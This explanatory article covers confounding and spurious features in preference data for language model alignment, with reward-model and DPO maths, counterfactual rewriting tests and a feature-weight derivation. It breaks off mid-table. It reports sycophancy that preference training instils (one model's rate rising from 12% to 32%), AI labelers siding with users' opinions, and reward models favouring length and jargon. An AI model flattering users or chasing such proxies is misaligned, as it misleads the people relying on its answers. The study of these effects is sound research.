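# Confounding in preference data for language model alignment

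## What a preference pair is and how it can be confounded

Developers use preference data to align language models, which means training them to behave as people want. The data consist of preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. The label doesn't include the reason for the choice. Two responses almost always differ in many ways, so a model trained on these pairs can pick up a difference that had little to do with why the better response was better. Researchers call such data confounded. In statistics, a confounder is a common cause of two things that makes one look like the effect of the other.

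*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real pair from PRISM, a dataset of people's choices among the answers of many models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", which was wrong. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is wise to check a current source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, presumably because it was right. But it was also longer and more cautious, and a stronger model had written it. The label would be the same whichever of these was the reason for the choice.

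### How developers collect pairs

Comparisons come late in a language model's training. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and then to imitate demonstrations, which are good responses that people have written. Demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct response. Liu and colleagues point out that people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

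The labeler is the person or model that makes the comparison. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes an influential early procedure. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36. Labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. They had to guess what the writer of the prompt wanted, since many prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

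Later projects vary the procedure. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of what people want from assistants that remember things about them, used a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, they favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so unstable that the study tested models only on the strong ones. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used a large language model as the labeler, which cut costs and made large controlled comparisons practical.

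A label is therefore a noisy measurement. Errors that are equally common in both directions do limited harm because they average out over many pairs, but errors and coincidences that tend to go in one direction don't average out.

### From pairs to a trained model

To learn from choices that are partly chance, researchers need a model of the chance. The usual one is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

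$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. This means we can learn only the relative rewards of responses from preference pairs.

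Confounding can enter through $r$. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that this one number sums up a response, but does not restrict which properties of the response affect it.

A reward model supplies an estimate of $r$. Developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust its parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

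where $y_w$ is the preferred response (the winner), $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The loss falls as the scores of winners rise above those of losers, and any property of the text that separates the two will do. Developers then train the language model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps it from straying far from the reference model, which is the model as it stands before preference training.

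Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the probability under the reference model. The best solution to the penalised problem has an exact form: take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving this for the reward gives

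$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is that best solution and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. Put the model in training in the place of $\pi$, and write $g(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. The result is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

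$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log g(y_w)-\beta\log g(y_l)\big)\big].$$

The reward of a response is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability under the reference model. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The difference in brackets is then $0.5(\log 2+\log 2)=\log 2$, and $\sigma(\log 2)$ is 2/3. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the difference is 0 and $\sigma(0)$ is 1/2.

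Each training step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and the change is larger when the current model ranks the two wrongly. Because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the step affects both the words that made the response better and the words that happened to appear with them.

### Three parts of a difference

Take a photograph of a stone clock tower whose hands stand at 11:20. A user asks a model that accepts images for a description, and the model gives two. The first reads:

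> A stone clock tower stands at the corner of a busy square, and its clock shows 11:20. The tower is without doubt the heart of the scene, drawing the eye of anyone who looks at the picture.

The second reads:

> There is a clock tower made of stone on the corner of a crowded square. The clock seems to show 3:55.

The second description gives roughly the time you would read if you mistook the hour hand for the minute hand. A labeler looks at the dial and prefers the first description. If the developers collect this feedback to make the model accurate, then accuracy is the intended feature, the property that the feedback should reward.

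Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, studied hallucinations in models of this kind, meaning statements that the image does not support. They split the difference $Y$ between a preferred and a rejected response into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n.$$

$Y_p$ is the truly preferred behaviour, such as being trustworthy and helpful. $Y_s$ is a shallow bias that correlates with the preferred label in the data but is unrelated to human judgement; the paper's example is that the preferred responses use certain words more often. $Y_n$ is linguistic variance, the many ways of saying the same thing. The equation is a way to sort differences, and nobody measures the three terms and adds them up. It sorts the differences in the clock tower example as follows.

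| Difference | Preferred description | Rejected description | Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the clock | 11:20, correct | 3:55, wrong | $Y_p$ |
| Length | 37 words, of which the last 20 add no checkable fact | 21 words | $Y_s$ |
| Tone | Certain ("shows", "without doubt") | Hedged ("seems to show") | $Y_s$ |
| Choice of words | "stone clock tower", "at the corner", "busy" | "clock tower made of stone", "on the corner", "crowded" | $Y_n$ |
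| Sentence structure | Opens with the tower; time in the same sentence | Opens with "There is"; time in its own sentence | $Y_n$ |

Putting length and tone in $Y_s$ assumes that preferred responses across the whole dataset tend to be longer and more certain, which a single pair cannot show. If most of the rejected responses had come from a weaker model that often opened with "There is", that opening would belong in $Y_s$ instead of $Y_n$, even if this pair stayed the same.

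$Y_s$ misleads training while $Y_n$ only slows it because differences in $Y_n$ average out to zero over many pairs and differences in $Y_s$ do not. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse DPO for a simplified model whose log-probabilities are, up to a normalising term, weighted sums of features. Near the reference model, every pair influences training about equally, and DPO changes each feature's weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature between preferred and rejected responses. If a feature counts as +1 when it appears in the preferred response and −1 when it appears in the rejected one, then using "busy" rather than "crowded", which is equally likely in either response, has a true average of zero. Chance typically moves the measured average about 0.1 above or below zero in 100 pairs, and about 0.01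 in 10,000. If the preferred response is the longer one in 60% of pairs, the average for length is 0.2, give or take 0.1 with 100 pairs and 0.01 with 10,000.

More data therefore averages out the effect of wording but reinforces what the model learns about length. Overcoming $Y_n$ takes extra labelling, as Yu and colleagues note in RLHF-V. More labelling doesn't help with $Y_s$ if the new pairs come from the same source, and Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in their search for a remedy in *Selective Tie Learning*. Even a feature that averages exactly zero can gain weight if it varies together with an intended one.

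Even $Y_p$ may not consistently favor one response. If the description with the correct time gave the wrong number of people in the square, the labeler would have to weigh one error against the other. Yu and colleagues found that labelers usually cannot agree on an overall ranking when each response has its own merits and flaws. If both descriptions gave the wrong time, a model could not learn the correct time from the label. For these reasons, the RLHF-V team had people correct the faulty segments of a response directly.

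### Three situations that share a name

Papers on alignment use "confounding" for at least three situations, and a remedy for one can fail in another.

In the strict sense, a confounder is a common cause of what a response contains and how the labeler judges it. A user's aim can be a confounder when the people who write the prompts also choose between the responses. Suppose one user needs the time and asks what a clock shows. Both responses are short and dry, and the user picks the correct one. Another user asks for a lively caption for a holiday album. Both responses are warm, and the user picks the warmer one. Each user's aim affected both the responses, through the prompt, and the choice between them. In the pooled data, warmth seems to be generally preferred because it varies only in the pair from the user who wanted it. A model trained on this data may then be effusive with the user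 who needed the time.

Separate labelers, such as those OpenAI hired, weaken this link. But they also have to guess what the user intended, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that they may guess wrong. If the data record the common cause, statistical methods can adjust for it.

A feature can also predict the label merely because it accompanies the better response. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) is a set of 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions for testing reward models. Strong closed-source models wrote a larger share of the preferred answers, and mid-sized models appear more often among the rejected ones. We would expect this if stronger models write better legal answers, even if the labelers did not care which model wrote each one. But any habit that the strong models share, such as how they open a paragraph, can then help predict the label.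 In statistical terms, the identity of the writing model is the confounder, because it affects both style and quality. Alignment papers tend to call the style the confounder instead.

Other features do sway the labeler but should not. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this with tone. The researchers gave several models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers, and the three researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more of them in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The estimated true rates depend on the researchers' own judgement, which they concede is not strictly unbiased. But the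 pattern also appeared when they grouped answers by how assertive other people rated them, regardless of the instruction. If the confident description of the clock tower had given the wrong time, a labeler might well have missed the error.

Hosking and colleagues call assertiveness a confounder. In a causal diagram, it would be a cause of the label in its own right, and one the developers do not want. The RLHF-V scheme has no category for it, because $Y_s$ by definition has nothing to do with human judgement. The table above can put tone under $Y_s$ only by using the broader definition from Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, who call a feature spurious "not because it cannot influence annotators" but because it should not determine what the model does in use. Tone fits this definition because a model that cannot read the dial should hedge, and training on the clock-tower pair discourages hedging.

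Their mathematics, however, relies on the stronger assumption that changing only the spurious features of a response would not change human preferences. This holds for a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't influence labelers. If a feature does influence labelers, the assumption can hold only for the preferences they would have on careful reflection, whereas the dataset contains the choices they actually made.

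Developers can test this assumption by rewriting the confident description in a hedged tone, without changing the time, and showing the labeler the new pair. If the labeler's choice stays the same, tone was only correlated with accuracy, and labels on more pairs like the new one will break the correlation. If the choice changes, new labels will carry the same bias as the old ones, so the developers have to set the label themselves, for instance by declaring two equally accurate descriptions a tie.

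"Deconfounded", like "confounded", is now used more loosely than it is in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. There, to deconfound is to isolate how changing one feature would affect the outcome, either by assigning the feature at random or by adjusting for the common causes. In *RLAIF-V*, a successor to RLHF-V by many of the same researchers, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the word for the more modest step of drawing all candidate responses from one model, with the same image, prompt and settings, and varying only the random seed. They argue that this eliminates "confounding factors such as the text style". It does remove the contrast between the habits of two different models, and it also aims to reduce ordinary variation in wording, which causal inference would class as noise.

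Two samples from one model can still differ in ways that correlate with accuracy. For example, a model that hedges when it is unsure what time a clock shows will hedge more often in its wrong descriptions. The labelling rule can add another correlation. In RLAIF-V, a second model checks each factual claim separately, turning "The clock reads around 11:20" into a yes-or-no question, and the response with fewer rejected claims wins. A short response has fewer claims that can fail, which gives it an advantage unrelated to care or skill. RLAIF-V guards against this length bias by dropping pairs whose preferred response is too short, until the average difference in length is below one word.

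In alignment papers, a deconfounded pair is one whose two responses differ only in the intended feature, as far as its makers can manage. For the clock tower, the pair could be the first description and a copy of it with 3:55 in place of 11:20. The two would have the same length, the same tone and otherwise identical wording, so the labeler would have only the time to judge.

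## Which features go with the preferred label and how they are measured

Unlike the last clock-tower pair, most published pairs differ in more than one feature, so a developer looking for spurious features starts by counting. For lists, the developer takes every pair in which only one response contains a list and counts how often labelers preferred that response. If they preferred it half the time, the presence of a list doesn't help predict the label.

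In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) counted how often labelers chose the response with a given feature when the other response lacked it. They used 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. Labelers chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time and the one with technical jargon 54.4% of the time. The jargon figure is weak evidence of a preference, since even with 500 such pairs it would be only about two standard errors above 50%.

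### What labelers like

Some of these correlations come from labelers' tastes. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) looked for features that predict the label in seven datasets, holding the difference in length constant. On LMArena, a website where users choose between two models' answers, responses with headings, lists and bold type won 19 percentage points more often. In Community Alignment, a set of conversations about values, responses in paragraphs rather than bullet points won 48 points less often. In HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, responses that expressed uncertainty won 14 points less often.

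*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts an analysis of human preference data by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that labelers were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. The paper also notes that labelers who work under the same conditions may share a bias, in which case checking whether they agree with one another won't reveal it.

Language models used as labelers favor some features more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet pairs of answers to opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is just lazy. The models chose the answer that agreed more with the user in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

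The features a model favors when it labels responses can differ considerably from those of the responses it writes. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh et al., 2024) compares the two for 13 factors, including length, fluency and the number of facts. The score for each factor is the number of pairs in which the better response has more of it, minus the number in which it has less, divided by the total number of pairs, including ties. A score of 1 means that the better response always has more of the factor.

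In one study, GPT-4o wrote summaries meant to deserve marks from 1 to 5. Length scored 0.978, so the summaries written for higher marks were nearly always longer. For people choosing between summaries, the top factor was whether the summary kept the intent of the original post, at 0.596. When GPT-4o judged existing summaries, its ranking of the factors had a rank correlation of 0.822 with the human ranking, compared with 0.156 when it wrote the summaries itself. Mixtral, a weaker model, reached 0.244 as a judge. A strong AI labeler may therefore add less length bias than the AI-written responses it chooses between, although two labelers can rank factors in the same order and still give them very different weights.

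In newer data, the preferred response still tends to be longer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, found that in a fifth of the pairs labelled by a GPT model, the preferred response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. The corresponding figure was 564 tokens for pairs in which no judge compared the responses and the preferred one always came from the larger of two models.

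### When different models write the two responses

Developers call that second recipe delta learning. It saves the cost of a judge, but it ties every habit of the two writers to the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how strongly. Suppose someone tries to guess the preferred response from one feature $f$ alone, picks the response that has it, and tosses a coin when both or neither do. If the writer of the preferred responses uses the feature at rate $p_c$ and the writer of the rejected ones at rate $p_r$, the guesser is right with probability

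$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert,$$

provided that the guesser bets on whichever direction is more common. To see why, let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the preferred response has the feature and $b$ the share in which only the rejected one does. The guesser is right in $a+\tfrac12(1-a-b)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a-b)$ of all pairs, and $a-b$ equals $p_c-p_r$ because pairs in which both responses have the feature add equally to both rates. If one model uses headings in 70% of its responses and the other in 20%, headings alone reveal the label 75% of the time.

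An average over the whole dataset can hide a feature's association with the preferred label. If the larger model uses more headings than the smaller one in mathematics but fewer in letters, the differences may cancel out. A model trained on the data can still distinguish the two tasks and learn a different shortcut for each.

Drawing responses from a pool of many models weakens the correlation, because the model that uses more headings then produces the preferred response in some pairs and the rejected one in others. Curci and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't help with features that stronger models share, such as longer answers. Their experiments suggest that it matters which models generate the responses. A small OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 points on four benchmarks when trained on responses from many models, and lost 0.1 when trained on responses from fixed pairs of models.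 An AI judge had also labelled the data from many models, which could explain part of the gap, but adding responses from more models without a judge recovered some of the loss for most of the models tested.

Many datasets pair a response from a stronger model with one from the model in training. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, chose this design because it produced better models than pairing two of the trained model's own responses. But *More is Less* (2025) found that models trained only on their own responses were better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Performance on general tasks was about the same either way, so a developer who tested only those tasks would miss the difference in safety.

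Some differences between the models that write preferred and rejected responses are not visible in the text. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, and then objected to the answer, for example with "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". They defined a model's sycophancy rate as how often it switched to a wrong answer. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred responses in the delta-learning half of the OLMo 3 data, had a rate 22.5 times that of Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones.

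The researchers looked for sycophancy in the data and found none. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. A user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, and none of the replies were sycophantic. Preference training on the full data still raised the sycophancy rate of OLMo 3 from 12% to 32%. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone raised it to 35%, while training on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%. Since the prompts and responses were the same, the direction of the labels must have caused the difference. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly over the dataset. Reading pairs one at a time, or counting the features that a developer thinks of, would not reveal such a signal.

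### Changing one feature at a time

Counts like these can't show which of several features a labeler or a reward model responds to. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes this complaint about research on sycophancy, where most of the evidence is observational and doesn't separate the possible causes. A counterfactual test does separate them, by changing one feature and leaving the rest of the response alone:

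1. Take a response and have a language model rewrite it with one feature changed, as in the hedged copy of the confident clock-tower description.
2. Let the reward model score both versions.
3. Repeat this for many responses, and count how often the version with the feature gets the higher score, or average the difference in scores.
4. Show the same pairs to people and compare their choices with the scores.

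Without the last step, the test shows only that the reward model responds to the feature. That response is not a flaw if people reading the same two versions respond the same way.

The first step is where the test can go wrong, because language models rarely change just one thing. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this with a question that has a known answer: does a reward model care whether a film review starts with a vowel? It shouldn't. The researchers added typos to the reviews that did start with a vowel, and then had GPT-4o rewrite each review so that it no longer did, or the other way round. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, which nobody had asked it to do. One of the reviews went through these versions:

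| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some" | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some" | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The typos lower the score by two points, but comparing the original with the rewrite would attribute that drop to starting with a vowel. The remedy is to rewrite the rewrite with the feature put back, then compare the two rewrites. Both have been through GPT-4o and neither has typos, so the difference in their scores is zero, which is the correct estimate of the vowel's effect.

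In general, let $y$ be a response to prompt $x$ that has the feature, $y'$ the rewrite without it, and $y''$ the rewrite of $y'$ with the feature restored. The estimated effect of the feature is the average of

$$R(x,y'')-R(x,y'),$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. For responses that lack the feature to begin with, the first rewrite adds it and the second takes it away. As the researchers added more typos, a comparison of unaltered reviews and a comparison of originals with single rewrites both showed a growing effect of the first letter. Double rewriting kept the estimate near zero.

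Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their influence on the score simply adds to that of the feature. Typos fit the first assumption well, since GPT-4o corrects them whichever way it is rewriting. Length fits it less well, because a model that lengthens a response may add facts, and one that shortens it may drop them. The long version then has more content, and the second rewrite doesn't cancel the difference. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the longer version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise adds a recommended duration (30 minutes a day) and a hormone (cortisol).

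Even so, when Reber and colleagues applied both methods to several reward models that did well on a standard benchmark, the simple comparison of longer and shorter responses gave a much larger effect of length than double rewriting did. They suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artifact of the simple comparison. Long responses in ordinary data often differ from short ones in other ways that raise the score.

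Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used GPT-4o-mini to write longer and shorter versions of responses, and a classifier to discard versions whose meaning had changed. They called a pair length-biased if changing the length reversed a reward model's ranking in more than half of the comparisons. By this standard, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.4%) were length-biased.

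That figure isn't an estimate for preference data as a whole, because the researchers kept only pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer and replaced the original labels with the rankings of a small reward model based on OpenLLaMA-3B. A related reward model, their baseline for later experiments, scored 48.6% on a benchmark of pairs where guessing would score about 50%. When a reward model is that unreliable, almost any edit will flip some of its rankings.

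### Five features compared with human choices

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* combines double rewriting with the fourth step of the test. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose five features common in language model writing: length, structure (lists), unnecessary jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For each feature, they had GPT-4o write two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, one with more of the feature. Four reward models trained on the Skywork data scored both versions. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. Most judges were online workers, but the paper's authors judged the pairs for vagueness, where the questions concerned research on language technology.

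The study uses two metrics. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature in pair $i$, and 0 otherwise. Let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{Skew}=\frac1N\sum_i m_i,\qquad \text{Miscalibration}=\frac1N\sum_i\lvert m_i-h_i\rvert.$$

Skew is how often the reward model favours the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people on individual pairs. A model can match the human skew exactly and still be badly miscalibrated, for example if it favours jargon in half of the pairs and people favour it in the other half.

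The reward models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and people did in 33.7%. The models favoured the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people did in 20.9%. The models favoured the version with more structure in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so about equally often. Miscalibration, the rate at which the models and people disagreed, was roughly 15% for structure, the lowest of the five features, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. A model that picked the jargon version at random in 47.5% of pairs would have disagreed with people about 49% of the time, so on jargon the reward models' scores predicted people's choices no better than random picks at that rate.

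Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The paper's agreement figures imply that about 22% of individual human votes also went against the majority. This comparison favors the human voters, because each person's vote helped form the majority, but the reward models still did clearly worse than a single human judge.

The correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so the reward model favoured what people mildly disliked. The researchers suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. This fits the figures for structure and jargon, which labelers in the Skywork sample tended to choose, but it doesn't explain length. In that sample, the correlation between length and human choice was about the same as on the rewritten pairs,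 where people mostly chose the shorter version. Either the 2,500 pairs don't represent the rest of the data, or the preference for length came from somewhere else, such as the language models the reward models were built from.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to train the preferences away. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. The new pairs set the original preferred response against a rejected response with, say, extra jargon, which reverses the usual association between the feature and the label. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature and trained the reward models further on them, in some cases with ordinary pairs mixed in. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, hardly changed. The changes for each feature, in percentage points with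 95% confidence intervals, were uneven:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

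Miscalibration clearly fell only for vagueness and jargon. It may have risen slightly for structure and sycophancy. Before the new pairs were added, the reward models favoured structure about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often than people did. A plausible explanation for the rise is that the new pairs always put the feature in the rejected answer, which pushed the models away from it even when they had not favoured it too often.

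The new pairs may also have introduced another correlation. GPT-4o had rewritten every rejected response but none of the preferred ones, so its habits, such as fixing typos, went with the rejected label. Double rewriting protected the test pairs from this problem, but the training pairs had gone through only one rewrite.

### Finding features nobody named in advance

All of these tests start from a feature that someone suspects. *What's in My Human Feedback?* describes a three-step method for finding features without choosing them in advance. First, each response is converted into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and one embedding in each pair is subtracted from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to describe its input with a few active features, then learns 32 features for the dataset, of which about four are active in a typical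 pair. Second, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the responses, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the description doesn't predict where it is active. Third, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when the difference in length is held constant.

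Movva and colleagues checked the results against the reasons that some labelers had written for their choices, which the method never used. The reason matched at least one active feature in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The features predicted labels with a score of 0.672, where guessing scores 0.5, but a reward model reached 0.766, so the features still miss a fair part of what drives the choices. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. The method can find a preference for emojis, but it couldn't separate that preference from accuracy in a set of mathematics problems.

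The first two steps show which preferences a dataset can reveal. They don't need labels, so developers can run them before paying anyone to compare responses. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed participants to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked a single model for four responses with diverse values, and these differed more in substance.

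The same feature can also be associated with the preferred label in one dataset and the rejected label in another. Flippant jokes raised a response's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. Developers often train on a mixture of such datasets, and the label alone doesn't identify which audience it came from.

Another tool, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), prompts a language model to propose principles that would explain the labels. Movva and colleagues compared it with their own method, which found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for surface features such as length thresholds and counts of list items. In RewardBench 2, a newer test set for reward models, it found length and formatting cues without being told to look for them. Even in the Ties subset, which its makers had tried to keep neutral,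 a length feature doubled the odds that a response was the preferred one.

These searches find only correlations. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a counterfactual test. It proposes features that could explain why a reward model's scores conflict with human judgments, and keeps an explanation only if changing the feature in both directions changes the scores as predicted.

### When the feature helps the reader

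A feature that predicts the label may be spurious, or it may be part of what makes a response good. Movva and colleagues warn that they can't tell whether the features they found caused people's choices. In Community Alignment, for example, responses that stressed sustainability won 34 points less often. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the labelers placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The labelers were right to mark down the irrelevant responses, but a reward model could learn to penalise the topic even when people ask about it.

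Formatting is partly a matter of individual taste. Labelers in Community Alignment strongly preferred lists overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Any fixed rule for or against lists would therefore displease at least that share of labelers.

Length is the hardest case, because a longer answer can contain more detail or more padding. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, asked GPT-4o to infer why people had made 18,319 choices on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. It named thoroughness in 39% of cases and conciseness in 15%. These reasons are GPT-4o's guesses, made with the winner already known. However, 50 other people who saw a sample of the choices picked the guessed reason more than 70% of the time from a list that included unrelated ones.

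If the guesses are roughly right, many users wanted the detail that made the winning answers long. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that people chose the longer version in only a third of pairs, but GPT-4o was instructed to add length and change nothing else, so that result is compatible with this explanation. A developer who completely removed the effect of length from the data would also remove some of the reward for detail.

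## How training turns a correlation into learned behaviour

When a longer answer is preferred because it contains more detail, a model can learn to value the detail, the length, or both. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya and colleagues derive a formula for the weight each feature gets after DPO in their simplified model. With a little more algebra, the formula also gives the conditions under which a feature correlated with the preferred label gets no weight.

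### The weights that DPO settles on

Describe each response by a list of numbers $f(x,y)$, one per feature, such as accuracy and length. In the simplified model, training can change the probability of a response only through one weight per feature:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot f(x,y)}.$$

The product $\theta\cdot f$ multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. All weights start at zero, so the model starts out identical to the reference model. A positive weight on length makes long responses more probable than they are under the reference model.

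Let $d=f(x,y_w)-f(x,y_l)$ be the difference in features between the preferred and the rejected response. The DPO loss for the pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\theta\cdot d)$, and its slope with respect to the weights is $-\beta\,(1-\sigma(\beta\,\theta\cdot d))\,d$. For small $z$, $1-\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12-\tfrac z4$; the error stays below 0.02 as long as $z$ is between −1 and 1. Averaging over the dataset gives

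$$\text{slope}\approx-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu+\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\theta,\qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}[d],\quad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[dd^\top].$$

Here $\mu$ lists the average difference in each feature, and $\Sigma$ is a table of average products: its entry for accuracy and length is the average of the accuracy difference times the length difference. Training comes to rest where the slope is zero:

$$\Sigma\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

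The $\mu$ term raises the weight of every feature that correlates with the preferred label. The $\Sigma$ term offsets more of this increase as the model gets better at predicting the labels. Through $\Sigma$, weight on accuracy also reduces the upward push on the weight for length if the two features vary together.

### An example with two features

Take accuracy as the intended feature and length as the spurious one, and scale both so that their mean squared differences are 1. Suppose the average product of the two differences, the cross term, is 0.5, so that the more accurate response also tends to be longer. With weights in units of $2/\beta$, the equilibrium is

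$$\theta_i+0.5\,\theta_s=\mu_i,\qquad 0.5\,\theta_i+\theta_s=\mu_s,$$

where $i$ stands for intended and $s$ for spurious. Solving for the weight on length gives $\theta_s=(\mu_s-0.5\,\mu_i)/0.75$. The table shows what happens as the average length difference and the cross term vary.

| $\mu_i$ (accuracy) | $\mu_s$ (length) | Cross term | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
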